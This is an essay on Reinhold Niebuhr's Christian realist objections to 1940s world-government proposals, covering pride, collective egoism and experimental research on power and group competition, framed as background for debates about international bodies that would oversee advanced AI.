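# Christian realist warnings about the power of a world authority, and their bearing on international control of advanced AI

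## The world government debate of the 1940s and the Christian realists

Christian realism is the view that political ethics must reckon with human sin and self-interest at every level of society without giving up the claims of justice. Its best-known exponent was the American Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr. In the 1940s a large movement hoped to end war by founding a world government. Niebuhr and like-minded Christians objected, and later readers have usually drawn from their writings the warning that pride, group selfishness and the will to power would persist in a world government and could make it a tyranny. Niebuhr himself was more guarded. He mainly argued that world government was impossible, treated tyranny as a danger that a sound order must check, and wanted the great powers to form the core of that order.

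If the warning is sound, it applies to some degree to any world authority, meaning any body with power to make and enforce decisions over states, even if it falls short of a full world government. Some proposals for international control of advanced AI would create such authorities, with power to inspect, restrict, license or build AI systems, and the people running them would have the same human failings that concerned Niebuhr.

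### What the advocates wanted

The US Senate approved the United Nations Charter by 89 votes to 2 on July 28, 1945, nine days before the bombing of Hiroshima. In *World Government vs. World Community*, Richard Fagley (1946) recalled that the peace movement then quickly split between those who still considered the United Nations the attainable next step and those who thought the bomb was an overwhelming argument for immediate world federation.

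The federalists did not consider the new organization a government. In a discussion with the philosopher Mortimer Adler, the economist Rexford Tugwell called it "simply periodic meetings among entirely sovereign nations" and said that only a real government could keep the bomb from going off. The discussion appears in The Great Ideas' *The Making of World Government* (2023).

The journalist Emery Reves wrote the movement's best-seller, *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945). Goronwy Rees summarized its argument in a review, The Spectator's *The Scapegoat* (1947). Reves argued that law reconciles people's conflicting interests inside a state, but no law binds states themselves, so each follows its own interest. That was tolerable while states were largely self-sufficient and had little contact. Modern industry brings them into constant contact, and science makes their conflicts worse. Reves concluded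 that war would stop only when states gave up their sovereignty to a larger unit, and he wanted two or more democracies to begin by federating. If the Soviet Union refused to join, war might still come, and he preferred that it then be a civil war fought for an ideal. Rees thought this an absurd end to an argument about how to avoid war. He also thought Reves was wrong to blame the legal fact of sovereignty, since Monaco is fully sovereign and frightens nobody, so the danger must lie in power.

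The book sold well all the same. Its publishers said its great success began on the day Hiroshima was bombed. In April 1947, the interviewer in Federation's *Interview with Emery Reves* (1947) credited it with hundreds of thousands of copies in the United States and publication in seventeen other countries.

Adler and two colleagues at the University of Chicago, G. A. Borgese and Richard McKeon, told the university's head, Robert Hutchins, that the university, which had taken a lead in atomic research, should now take the lead in research on world institutions. Hutchins had already called on the radio for institutions stronger than the Charter six days after Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. The resulting Committee to Frame a World Constitution worked from November 1945 to July 1947 on a *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution*, which the University of Chicago Press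 published in 1948. As Time magazine described the draft, voters would elect one delegate for every million people on earth, and the delegates would choose a chief executive and a legislative council.

Other advocates wanted much less. Thomas Finletter, a former special assistant to the Secretary of State, distinguished "full" from "limited" world government in his 1948 lecture *World Government*. A full world government, the kind he attributed to the Chicago group, would have powers over trade, tariffs, migration and general criminal law as well as armaments. Finletter called that completely unrealistic for the visible future. His limited world government would be the United Nations with an amended Charter, able only to enforce laws on armaments and against aggression.

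The largest American organization, the United World Federalists, adopted the limited version as its program. It formed in February 1947, when five groups met in North Carolina and merged. Jon Yoder's *The United World Federalists* documents how far the idea had spread. The organization had about 18,000 members at the start and 45,000 in 720 chapters by 1949. In a 1946 Gallup poll, 52 percent of Americans favored joining in abolishing national armed forces and leaving an international police force to keep the peace, while 24 percent were against. Connecticut voters endorsed the federalist position in 1948 by 130,548 to 11,467. In 1949 twenty-two senators and more than a hundred members of the House sponsored a resolution to make world federation a declared goal of American foreign policy.

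Advocates of world government thought it was urgent because they believed every alternative would end in catastrophe. Cord Meyer, a Marine veteran and the first leader of the United World Federalists, titled his 1947 book *Peace or Anarchy*. Finletter had just spent six months on a presidential commission on air policy, which concluded that the United States could not count on being the only country with atomic bombs in quantity beyond the start of 1953. The commission also thought that missiles able to hit a city from 5,000 miles away were feasible within five years. Finletter said that unless America led the way to limited world government very soon, a world war was inevitable and would destroy both sides.

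The federalists disagreed about how to achieve a world government. Some hoped to persuade governments to amend the UN Charter, and others wanted directly elected delegates to write a world constitution. Reves thought this dispute was irrelevant. In his *Address given by Emery Reves (Luxembourg, 5 September 1948)*, he told a federalist congress that no federation by consent would come until those who believed in it acquired power, by which he meant tens of millions of convinced people. The federalists never won that many supporters. Yoder describes how, as the Cold War hardened and internationalists came under suspicion, the United World Federalists reduced their case to a plea for the United Nations as a means of restraining the Soviet Union. Meyer left to join the CIA in 1951.

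### Niebuhr and his texts

Niebuhr (1892–1971) began as a liberal pastor, gave up pacifism, and taught from 1928 at Union Theological Seminary in New York. He was the founding editor of the journal *Christianity and Crisis* and from 1940 made the case for American involvement in the war. The diplomat George Kennan, himself a leading realist, called him "the father of us all", as Providence (2020) records. The texts that matter most for the argument about world authority are these:

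- *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), on why groups behave worse than the individuals in them. Little (2012), in *The Recovery of Liberalism*, picks out its attack on the "utopian illusion" that a collective good will satisfy individual self-interest.
- *The Nature and Destiny of Man* (1941–43), his main work of theology, with his fullest account of pride.
- An essay of October 1942 in *Christianity and Crisis*, which sorts the current plans for the postwar world.
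- *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), a defense of democracy whose last chapter takes up the world community.
- "The Myth of World Government" (*The Nation*, March 1946).
- "The Illusion of World Government" (*Foreign Affairs*, April 1949).
- *The Structure of Nations and Empires* (1959), a long historical study of political order.

### Idealists and realists

Niebuhr's (1942) essay appeared almost three years before Hiroshima, but the positions it describes are recognizably those of the later debate. He divided the planners into idealists, who start from the goal, and realists, who start from where nations stand now. He thought the two groups ultimately differed over the problem of power. In his view, every society has some dominant power at its center, and whatever justice it achieves rests on some balance among the forces within it.

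Some idealists ignored power altogether. They believed that nations claim absolute sovereignty because international law has wrongly allowed them to, and that a better law would end these claims. Niebuhr answered that the self-will of nations does not come from a legal theory, so refuting the theory will not restrain it. By 1944 he considered this group too small to deserve much attention.

A more sophisticated group knew that law needs force and proposed a federation with an international police. The postwar plans of the Chicago committee and the United World Federalists were of this kind. Niebuhr complained that such people imagined a central pool of power "without asking what tributaries are to fill the pool". They liked to cite the founding of the United States. He pointed out that the American states had surrendered some of their sovereignty during a desperate war, and even then had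 not surrendered enough. When they took the final step, he added, many kept mental reservations that it took a civil war to remove.

One school of realists trusted only in a new balance of power between nations. Its ablest spokesman was Nicholas Spykman, who wrote *America's Strategy in World Politics*. Niebuhr admired the book's grasp of geography and economics, but he held that a balance with nobody to organize it is potential anarchy, because one new factor, such as German air power, can upset it. The other realists wanted one or more dominant nations to organize the world, whether America alone, America with Britain, or those two with Russia and China. Niebuhr thought this the more hopeful program, and conceded that any workable order would look like imperialism to idealists who do not take power seriously. A year later, in *The Pillars of Peace* (1943), he still insisted that a durable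 peace must rest on an accord between the dominant powers. But he thought the champions of great-power rule worried too little about justice. An Anglo-American imperium could be a great deal better than a Nazi one, he wrote, and still not good enough to bring peace. He argued that smaller nations needed a constitutional voice to keep the strong from abusing their position.

He sided with the realists "on the whole" but spent a good part of the essay on their faults. He thought they were slow to see when a situation was truly new and forgot that respect for moral aspirations is a source of power. He also saw danger on both sides of the constitutional problem. Letting small states set policies they had no means to carry out might lead to new anarchy, while "unchecked dominant power could become a new source of tyranny". He closed by calling some form of world community "the most compelling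 command of our day".

Niebuhr opposed world government but wanted much of what its advocates wanted. Moore (2020), in *Niebuhr on the UN, Globalization, and the Potential for National Transcendence*, notes that he strongly supported the United Nations and even valued the great powers' veto there, because it let them cooperate where possible while blocking action they did not agree on. William Scheuerman, in *What Cosmopolitans Can Learn from Classical Realists*, finds that several realists of the period accepted a world state as a distant goal.

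### Two objections that are easy to confuse

Critics of the federalists tended to argue both that nations were not ready for a common government and that such a government could be dangerous, two claims that need different evidence. Fagley spent most of his article on the first, then added, citing the Yale scholar William Fox, that a world monopoly of force would be dangerous if it came before a community of values. Herbert Briggs also combined the two in *The Problem of World Government*, an editorial for the *American Journal of International Law*. He wrote that a world legislature would have no common standards to work with, and that the alternative was "arbitrary world power by the few".

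The impossibility objection is that nobody can create a world government without a world community, meaning shared loyalties, customs and trust among peoples that would let it rule largely by consent. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, Niebuhr (1944) compared government to a head, which a body needs but which cannot create a body. Existing nations grew from a core of common ancestry, culture or memory, very often the memory of a shared enemy, and their governments expressed a unity that already existed. A world state would have no such core. Niebuhr therefore thought the step from nations to a world state was different in kind from every earlier enlargement of political communities, and he was not certain that it could ever happen.

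Niebuhr returned to the point in "The Myth of World Government". As Robin Lovin explains in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, Niebuhr's target was the idea of a social contract, in which separate parties create a government by agreeing to found one. Niebuhr argued that every community had a long history of "organic cohesion" before it deliberately changed its own constitution, and that the peoples of the world had no such shared history in 1946. He also noticed that much of the enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian, which made Russia unlikely to join one.

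The federalists' answer was the bomb. The editor Norman Cousins called it an "atomic solvent" because he expected fear of annihilation to dissolve the old attachment to sovereignty. The best part of Fagley's article is his reply that hardly anyone feared atomic war in general. Americans feared a future Soviet stockpile and Russians feared the existing American one, and such fears drive nations apart. The American states had united against Britain, France and Spain, but a world state would have no outsider to unite against. The federalists' defeat fits Fagley's objection but does not quite prove it. Yoder blames the defeat partly on their own loss of nerve, and he admits that nobody can document what might have happened otherwise.

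The tyranny objection assumes that a world government has been created. Its rulers would command enough force to overcome any likely resistance, and their subjects might have no way to check or remove them. Federalists usually replied that the government would have limited powers. Briggs did not think this settled anything, because the important question was who would decide the limits. He argued that a government with the authority to define its own powers is a world state, however few it exercises at first. The only real alternative he saw was a body with authority granted and limited by treaty. He added that "preponderant military power" must be located somewhere, and that on inspection it belongs to Russia, the United States or some other nation.

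Meyer's better reply was that without world government, the United States would have to stay permanently ready for war, which would push it toward the kind of totalitarian state it was arming against. On his account, tyranny was a risk either way, so critics of a world authority also had to weigh the dangers of a world of armed rivals.

Niebuhr gave more space to the objection that world government was impossible than to the warning that it would be dangerous. In 1944 he wrote that a world with so little holding it together would need more coercion than is compatible with justice. But he said it "may be idle" to estimate such perils while there was a "previous issue", whether nations would give up any sovereignty at all. He expected the victorious powers to be more tempted to act alone than to conquer.

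The tyranny objection is still the one that matters for what follows, because it can hold where the impossibility objection fails. Conquerors do not need a world community, and Niebuhr thought the Nazis had come close enough to success to show how conquest might happen without one. A few great powers might not need one either, if they agreed to give a narrow body real force over a single technology. In both cases, someone would hold the power that the impossibility objection had seemed to rule out, with no world community to restrain its use.

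## Pride and the will to power in those who rule

Niebuhr's view of human nature led him to expect that the holders of such power would misuse it. He developed that view in *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, which grew out of his 1939 Gifford Lectures at Edinburgh. Bob Patterson, in *Existential Anthropology*, considers the book Niebuhr's most mature statement and finds that his later writings did not essentially change it. The account is theological, but most of its steps are also claims about how people behave, so a reader who rejects the theology can still ask whether they are true.

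### From anxiety to the will to power

Human beings are finite. They die, they know little, and they depend on things they do not control. Animals share these limits, but people can also step back from their own lives, see the limits and imagine being without them. Niebuhr called this capacity freedom. A deer runs from a wolf it can smell, but a person with a full larder and no enemy in sight can still worry about next year's harvest, the neighbors' intentions and death.

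Niebuhr's word for this condition was anxiety. Political Theology Network's *Niebuhrian Insights on Human Nature and Anxiety for A Time of Crisis* quotes his description of it as "the inevitable concomitant of the paradox of freedom and finiteness". He compared man to a sailor climbing a mast, anxious both about reaching the crow's nest and about falling into the waves. Anxiety is not a fault in itself, and it drives people to build and discover as well as to do harm. In TIME's profile *Faith for a Lenten Age*, he calls it "the internal precondition of sin", which is not yet sin because a person might always answer it with faith.

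Niebuhr thought that people try to make themselves secure. Since nobody can be fully secure, they can feel so only by denying their limits, and he called that denial pride. He held that pride is inevitable but not necessary, meaning that everyone gives in to it but nothing forces them to, so everyone remains responsible. This doctrine is awkward, but the political argument depends only on the weaker claim that nearly everyone who holds power gives in to pride to some degree.

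In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, Niebuhr argued that liberal thinkers wrongly assumed human beings have a simple survival instinct and would be harmless once they had enough. He thought the human will to live always turns into something larger. It can become a desire to fulfill one's nature, which people achieve only by giving themselves to others. It can also become a will to power, a desire for "power and glory", because people foresee dangers and try to become safer by becoming stronger, and because they dimly sense their own insignificance and make up for it with pretension. Unlike competition for food, competition for power and prestige cannot end with everybody satisfied, because one party's gain usually reduces somebody else's share.

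Commentators put the steps in different orders. In *Niebuhr on Human Nature*, pride leads to insecurity, and the will to power is a flawed attempt to cure that insecurity. Patterson, in Religion Online's *Man the Sinner*, starts from the unstable human position between nature and spirit, and adds that people become even more conscious of their insecurity once they have rejected their dependence on God. Both orders fit because Niebuhr was describing a cycle in which anxious people claim more than they have and become more anxious as a result.

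For the same reason, he did not expect more power to calm anyone. In *The Nature and Destiny of Man* he observed that the higher people rise, the more they fear falling, losing what they have or being found out. People used to acclaim fear obscurity far more than those who have never been acclaimed. If he was right, a ruler who had defeated every rival would still not feel safe.

This is probably the weakest step in the account. Power does end some fears. A rich state need not fear famine, and a state without armed neighbors need not fear invasion. Niebuhr's point holds better for fears of death, insignificance and overthrow, which no amount of power removes. Such fears have driven some rulers to ever harsher measures, but Niebuhr offered no way to estimate how many, and a theory built on vivid cases can make the worst rulers look typical.

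### Four forms of pride

Niebuhr distinguished pride of power, of knowledge, of virtue and of spirit. Gregory Hitzhusen sets them out with long quotations in Ohio State University's *Spiritual Anthropologies and Sustainability*.

Pride of power is the belief that one can be safe by being strong enough. The weak show it by seeking power over others, and the strong by using their power unjustly. Niebuhr counted the conquest of nature as part of this pride. He thought modern technology had tempted people to overestimate how much of their insecurity they could remove, and he quoted a cynical doctor's remark that modern man "has forgotten that nature intends to kill man". In *Discerning the Signs of the Times*, Niebuhr (1946) complained that the victors of the Second World War talked as if peace would be safe so long as the beaten enemy stayed "permanently humbled and maimed". He thought peace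 depended instead on whether each victor could moderate its own pride enough to get along with the others.

Pride of knowledge is the habit of treating a view from one place and time as the final truth. Niebuhr noticed that people with this pride are often good at spotting the same limitation in others. His usual example was the Marxists, who had developed the theory that class interest taints political ideas and applied it relentlessly to the middle class. But they exempted the working class, whose victory they regarded as the goal of history. He thought middle-class liberals had done no better, since they had earlier regarded their own class's victory in the same way.

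People show pride of virtue when they mistake their own moral standards for God's. Niebuhr blamed self-righteousness for "our most serious cruelties, injustices and defamations". He saw it in how the victors of 1945 divided the world into "peace-loving" nations and those that break the peace. The United Nations Charter had already opened membership to "peace-loving states" and let existing members judge which states qualified.

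Pride of spirit goes one step further and claims divine approval. Niebuhr thought it the worst form of pride because it puts a partisan interest beyond criticism. In his account, the medieval church had mixed eternal truths so thoroughly with the privileges of priests and aristocrats that the rising middle classes had to attack religion in order to attack feudalism. Rulers who are not religious can also fall into this pride. Niebuhr remarked that victorious nations become more inclined to usurp God's position the less they believe in a divine judgment above their own. *Reinhold Niebuhr’s Concept of Power* (Christianity Today, 1962) uses atomic energy to make the related point that people who make a new thing go on to give it an ultimate purpose.

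### Rulers who mean well

People with a low opinion of human nature often conclude that only a strong ruler can keep order. In the foreword to *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, Niebuhr replied that such pessimists are inconsistent, because they do not apply their pessimism to the ruler. Everyone is inclined to treat others unjustly, he argued, and "the possession of power aggravates this inclination".

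Good intentions do not exempt anyone from the will to power. Niebuhr thought the wish to serve others and the wish to dominate them are mixed at every level of human life, and that people always justify dominating others as a way of serving them. An official who wants a larger budget and a wider mandate can nearly always explain, sincerely, what good he would do with them. He cannot separate the two motives by examining himself, because he uses the explanation to reassure himself as well as everyone else.

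The first chapter of *Discerning the Signs of the Times*, a collection of sermons in essay form, gives the best account of how this works. Niebuhr contrasted forecasting the weather with judging other people. A forecaster may be wrong, but he has no personal interest in whether it rains. When people judge a rival, an ally or their own country's policy, their security and prestige are at stake, and the mind becomes "an instrument of the anxious self". One of his examples is a woman who underrates a rival's beauty, an error that studying aesthetics would not correct. Another is the treason trial of Marshal Pétain, who had governed France in collaboration with the Germans. Pétain said he had honestly tried to save his country, and his accusers said he had used its defeat to further old ambitions. Niebuhr thought the evidence favored the accusers. But he approved of the witnesses who would not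 swear to Pétain's motives, because people usually deceive themselves while deceiving others and end up with motives that are "honest" after the fact.

He concluded that nobody within history can judge it with complete impartiality, though some judges are better than others. Societies need courts and other bodies of what he called relative impartiality, and a wide education helps people see interests other than their own. But even a good court becomes an interested party when a dispute concerns the foundations of the society on which the court depends. He added that no genuine instruments of impartial justice yet existed among nations.

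This bears directly on a world authority, although Niebuhr did not draw the connection in that chapter. Much of its work might be technical, and inspectors can read an instrument with little bias. But deciding whether the reading justifies action against a particular country requires a judgment about friends and rivals, and the inspectors' skill with instruments does not carry over to that judgment.

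It also explains why Niebuhr worried so much about idealists. His "children of light" are people who believe that self-interest should answer to a higher law. He was on their side but thought them foolish, because they underestimated the power of self-interest among themselves as well as among their enemies. A cynic in high office knows what he is after, and others learn to discount what he says. An idealist who believes himself impartial sees no reason why anybody should check him, and regards those who try as opponents of the common good. His subordinates may feel the same way. Niebuhr argued that idealists' confidence makes others less suspicious of them than they would be of a cynic. He did not claim that idealists do more harm than cynics, and he had just lived through strong evidence to the contrary.

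His own remedy was religious. He thought that only people who feel subject to a judgment higher than their own will admit how dishonest their judgments are. He acknowledged that religion often fails to produce this effect and that secular idealists have sometimes shown more charity than believers. The remedy is also difficult to apply in practice, because nobody can check whether a ruler is contrite.

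### Hook's objection

Sidney Hook, a philosopher and follower of John Dewey, found this approach useless. In *New Failure of Nerve* (1943), he wrote that Niebuhr's theology had "a grand irrelevance to the specific patterns and problems of social life" and encouraged a defeatism better suited to conservatives than to Niebuhr's progressive politics. The reasoning behind the charge is that if all human beings are sinners, sin cannot explain why one government murders its subjects while another gives up power when it loses an election. Hook proposed scientific method instead, which he described as public and self-critical. People could use it to test political claims by their causes and consequences, show whose interests lay behind them, and build institutions for negotiation and compromise.

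Hook was right that a constant cannot explain a difference. But Niebuhr's theory also includes a variable, power. In *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, he argued that all people are equally sinners but not equally guilty. He wrote that the rich and powerful are no worse by nature than the poor. His claim that they commit more injustice, because they have more opportunity and temptation, is specific enough to be proved false.

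Constants also matter in design. Engineers account for gravity even though it does not explain why one bridge fell and another stood. Niebuhr was writing against reformers who blamed human evil on a single arrangement, such as bad government, private property or poor schooling, and expected people to behave well once it was gone. He complained that none of them asked how essentially good people had produced tyrannical governments in the first place. Reves reasoned much as these reformers did when he traced war to the legal fact of sovereignty. An essay for the Carnegie Council draws a similar contrast between Niebuhr, who traced power to an ego that hides its own motives from itself, and the French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose theory describes "oppression without an oppressor".

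Hook was more convincing than Niebuhr on remedies. Open criticism can expose the interest behind an official's claim whether or not the official is humble, and we cannot tell from the doctrine of original sin which institutions make such criticism effective. But Hook admitted that getting people to accept scientific method in human affairs was a separate problem. That problem is harder if Niebuhr was right, because the people with the most power to block an inquiry also have the most to lose from it.

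### Saiving's objection

In 1960 the theologian Valerie Saiving published *The Human Situation: A Feminine View*, which later feminist theologians took as a starting point. She argued that Niebuhr and other male theologians had described men's temptations as the human condition. Women in her society were more often tempted in the opposite direction, toward having too little self. They let others define them, scattered their attention over trivial demands, and gave up their own judgment and ambitions. A preacher who tells such a person to repent of pride and sacrifice herself makes her problem worse.

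Niebuhr did have a category for this, which he called sensuality, and he meant more by it than bodily appetite. As Hitzhusen explains in Ohio State University's textbook, sensuality is an attempt to escape from freedom, often by losing oneself in another person's vitality. But Niebuhr considered it a derivative of self-love and gave it far less attention than pride, so Saiving's criticism of his claim that pride is the basic human sin is still convincing.

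The argument about rulers survives because it only requires pride in the people who seek and hold high office, and ambitious people are more likely to seek it than self-effacing ones. Saiving's observation even adds to the warning, because a domineering chief needs deputies who will not contradict him, and people who have handed their judgment to someone else suit that job. It also points to a failure that Niebuhr's emphasis on pride can hide. An authority full of timid officials might never abuse its power but also never use it when it should.

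### The premise without theology

Niebuhr sometimes wrote as if only Christians could understand human nature properly. In *Niebuhr on Revelation*, the theologian Schubert Ogden agreed with much of Niebuhr's account of revelation but objected that his arguments generally veer off into "a self-serving apologetic" for Christianity. The political case, at least, doesn't require Christian belief, because it rests on history, which people of any religion or none can examine. Niebuhr deliberately left his theology undeveloped in *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, and he defended the doctrine of original sin there as emphasizing a fact to which "every page of human history attests".

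Hans Morgenthau reached a very similar conclusion without the doctrine. He was a German Jewish émigré who taught political science at Chicago and became the leading theorist of postwar realism. In *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946) he separated selfishness from the lust for power. Selfish people want food, shelter and safety, and they can get enough of them. The lust for power concerns a person's standing among others once survival is secure, and it has no natural limit. He wrote that it would be satisfied only when a person dominated every last man and so became like God. That is nearly Niebuhr's definition of pride, though Morgenthau used it to describe a psychological drive.

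Morgenthau and Niebuhr differed over where the drive for power comes from. Morgenthau treated it as a basic part of human nature, while Niebuhr saw it as a corruption of something good, arising from anxiety. Niebuhr's account explains why rulers so often describe conquest as self-defense and believe it. Morgenthau's is simpler and does not require ambitious people to be secretly afraid. Both men relied on history and introspection rather than measurement. They had also watched the rise of Hitler, which is a reason to take them seriously but also to wonder how far they generalized from an extreme case.

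### Experiments on power and conduct

The claim that power makes people behave worse is the part psychologists can most easily test. Observing officials does not settle it, because people who are already corrupt may seek office. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), avoided this problem by assigning power at random.

The researchers recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and made 162 of them leaders, who divided real money between themselves and anonymous followers sitting in the same room. A leader with one follower could leave the default payment alone, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points and leave the follower with 60 fewer. Selfish choices always reduced the total, with five points gained for every six lost. The researchers varied power by giving some leaders three followers instead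 of one, and by giving some a fourth option with a much larger gain. With one follower, that option gave the leader 150 extra points and took 180 from the follower.

Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39 percent predicted probability of making one of the selfish choices. The probability rose to 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with the fourth option, and 78 percent with both.

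The second experiment came closer to Niebuhr's concern. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked the participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 percent chose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. The 168 leaders then made decisions over fifteen rounds, and 72 of them received more power in two steps partway through. Selfish decisions were most common among leaders with both high power and high testosterone. Leaders who had scored high on a personality test for honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power, as the researchers had predicted it would.

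These results fit Niebuhr's second claim well but give less support to his explanation for it. The leaders were anonymous, faced no rivals and could not lose their positions, so they had little to be anxious about, yet many still took the money. Ordinary greed accounts for that. The design also does not separate the effect of power from other influences. The fourth option offered a larger prize as well as more discretion. Leaders with three followers may also have found the choice easier to excuse, because the loss was shared and each follower lost less than a single follower would have. Real offices have both features, but a critic could fairly say that the experiment measured temptation more than power.

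Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), used the same design and payment structure with 445 business students, 177 of them leaders. Having more payment options again enabled self-interested choices. The earlier result about followers held up only in part. Having more followers lowered the quality of leaders' moral reasoning, but there was only suggestive evidence that this in turn made them more selfish.

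The wider research on how power changes people's thinking is less reliable. Bendahan and colleagues cited earlier findings that powerful people are worse at seeing other people's points of view, which would have supported Niebuhr's argument. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists one replication of that work, by a large collaboration called Many Labs 3, and it failed. Another team repeated a study on whether power leads people to stereotype others and disputed its conclusions. The original researchers replied in *Social and Personal Power* that the new data largely supported them, and they blamed the weaker results on an unreliable measure. Many studies of this kind only ask people to remember or imagine having power, and participants may guess what the experimenter expects. Experiments that give people real control over real money deserve more trust, but the two described here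 used business students and fairly small sums.

The experiments also show large differences between people. About a fifth of the leaders with the most power declined to take advantage of it. Mead (2018), a follow-up to the testosterone finding, likewise begins from the observation that not everyone misuses power. This is compatible with Niebuhr, who wrote about a temptation and did not say that everyone acts on it to the same degree. The choice of officials therefore matters. Random assignment makes the experiments informative, but it also makes them unlike politics. Nobody in the Swiss classrooms had campaigned to be a leader, whereas the senior posts in a world authority would go to people who had wanted them, often for years, and had beaten others to get them.

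## Collective egoism and the self-interest of groups

The people who won those posts would rarely act for themselves alone, because most would feel some loyalty to the state, party or profession that had sent or promoted them. Niebuhr thought such loyalty often makes conduct worse, because collective egoism, the self-interest of groups, is stronger than the self-interest of individuals and less open to self-criticism.

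### The argument of 1932

Niebuhr argued in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* that people who are generous at home can still support a ruthless policy as citizens. He was answering the many liberals, religious and secular, who expected conflicts between classes and nations to fade as individuals became better educated or more devout. He had spent thirteen years as a pastor in Detroit, and according to *Modern Age*, the strikes there convinced him that liberals had not looked hard enough at human nature.

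He argues first that people restrain themselves when they can criticize their own conduct and see whom they are hurting. Citizens seldom meet the foreigners their government's policies affect, so they have little occasion to sympathize with them. A nation also has no mind of its own with which to examine itself, so it depends on members who are willing to criticize it. The majority easily mistakes these critics for enemies, because both seem to threaten national unity.

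Niebuhr wrote that "patriotism transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism," and he repeated the argument in later writings, according to PEN America's *The Self-Deceptions of Empire*. A soldier who risks his life for his country is behaving unselfishly, and devotion to a country looks noble beside devotion to a family or a business. But people who give their country everything are unlikely to question how it uses what they give, so its government gains power that few at home want to restrain. Niebuhr also saw a less admirable motive for patriotism, which is that people who have failed to win power or prestige for themselves can enjoy their nation's.

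Niebuhr called hypocrisy perhaps the most significant moral characteristic of a nation. He thought it unavoidable because citizens have consciences, and most would not sacrifice themselves for a plain grab of land or markets. A government that wants their full devotion has to present the national interest as a service to something universal, such as civilization or freedom. One of his examples was the Spanish-American War of 1898, which the United States entered in the name of Cuban freedom and ended by taking the Philippines. Ruling classes do much the same inside a country when they equate their own privileges with law and order.

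Niebuhr concluded that argument alone would never make a dominant group give up its advantages, so weaker groups needed power of their own, though he did not think every means was acceptable. He admired Gandhi's campaigns in India as a kind of coercion that left less hatred behind, and he suggested that Black Americans try similar methods.

### The revision of 1965

The title of *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) drew a sharper contrast between individuals and groups than Niebuhr could defend. In *Man's Nature and His Communities* (1965), his last major book, he reported a young friend's suggestion that he should have called it "The Not So Moral Man in His Less Moral Communities", and he more or less agreed. He still thought groups were worse than individuals, but only by degree, mostly because he now thought less of individuals. His account of pride had already moved him toward this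 lower view of individuals.

By the later book, Niebuhr had also come to think that people can care about others only after others have given them affection and security, and that consistent self-seeking defeats itself. Communities therefore produce much of the unselfishness that they later misuse.

Both changes matter for a world authority. If individuals are "not so moral" either, replacing national delegates with independent people of good character will not alone solve the problem. And if communities also make people better, an official's loyalty to colleagues can be useful as well as dangerous. Inspectors who are proud of their service may refuse bribes that isolated individuals would take.

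### Groups and individuals in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested Niebuhr's comparison, mostly with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or compete. A player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but if both compete, both do worse than if they had cooperated. Researchers have some people play as individuals and others as members of groups. They call the difference in how often the two compete the discontinuity effect.

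*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons of this kind and found that groups generally competed more than individuals did. The gap was larger when members made one decision together instead of deciding separately, when participants could talk freely, and when the conflict of interest was severe. It was also larger when the other side acted freely, or always cooperated under the experimenter's instructions, than when it returned the treatment it received. *When groups are more competitive than individuals* (Schopler, Insko and colleagues, 2001) had likewise found that groups compete more as interests diverge, while individuals do not.

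The gap between groups and individuals varies a good deal across experiments. In Wildschut and Insko's *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (2025), 398 British students each made a single choice. Members of groups competed 74 percent of the time and individuals 63 percent, a modest difference. When the two sides had equal power, the figures were 69 and 43 percent. Many of the earlier results rest on small samples. Only one of the 48 experiments behind the 2003 review had more than 398 participants.

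The reasons groups compete more are less certain. Group members distrust the other side more, and they can hide behind one another. They can also tell themselves that they are being greedy on behalf of their friends, which is close to Niebuhr's point about patriotism. Wildschut and Insko cite what is probably the best independent support for Niebuhr's claim that unselfishness feeds the selfishness of groups. In research they cite, guilt-prone people compete less than others when they play for themselves, but more when the experimenter draws their attention to their group's welfare. In a negotiation study they also describe, people who thought of themselves as closely connected to others used power more kindly when acting for themselves and more exploitatively when acting for a group.

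An experiment in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) shows how the pressure works. The paper quotes a later passage in which Niebuhr called groups more hypocritical and self-centered than individuals, and more ruthless about getting what they want. The researchers seated 236 women students in cubicles on two sides of a laboratory. Each talked by video with a woman on the opposite side and then chose whether to cooperate. The researchers told some participants that the three women on each side formed a group and would share their earnings. They also told some that they would later meet the others on their own side to discuss their decisions, and promised the rest anonymity.

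Group members who expected to answer for their choices competed half the time. Those who expected anonymity competed 26 percent of the time, which was not reliably different from the 17 percent among anonymous individuals playing for themselves. Accountability made no difference to how individuals played. Group members tended to believe that their own side wanted them to compete, but this belief clearly affected their choices only when they expected to be held accountable.

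The same paper describes an earlier experiment on how three-person groups reach decisions. When two members wanted to cooperate and one did not, the group cooperated in only 48 percent of cases. When two wanted to compete and one did not, the group competed in 91 percent. The lone advocate of cooperation hardly ever changed the group's decision, and Niebuhr's moral rebels had as little success.

Besides relying on students, this research is limited because most of the groups had existed for less than an hour. In the 2025 experiment the group members never met, and each decided alone after hearing that a majority vote would settle the group's choice. The effect might be much stronger in real nations, which have a history, a flag and dead to honor, though their diplomats, treaties and long experience of one another might weaken it.

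The choice of game matters even more. Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, tried other games, including Chicken, in which both players do worst if neither gives way. The effect disappeared when both sides lost heavily by competing. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* reports an experiment in which players could attack first for fear that the other side would. About 40 percent of individuals facing individuals struck first, and groups facing groups did so at almost the same rate. Groups seem to be greedier than individuals when they can gain at someone else's expense, but not more reckless when a clash would ruin everyone, which is the situation the federalists of the 1940s had in mind.

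### A body with no outsiders

The games all have two sides, as do Niebuhr's examples of national egoism. A world government would have no foreign rival, so an argument about nations may not apply to it.

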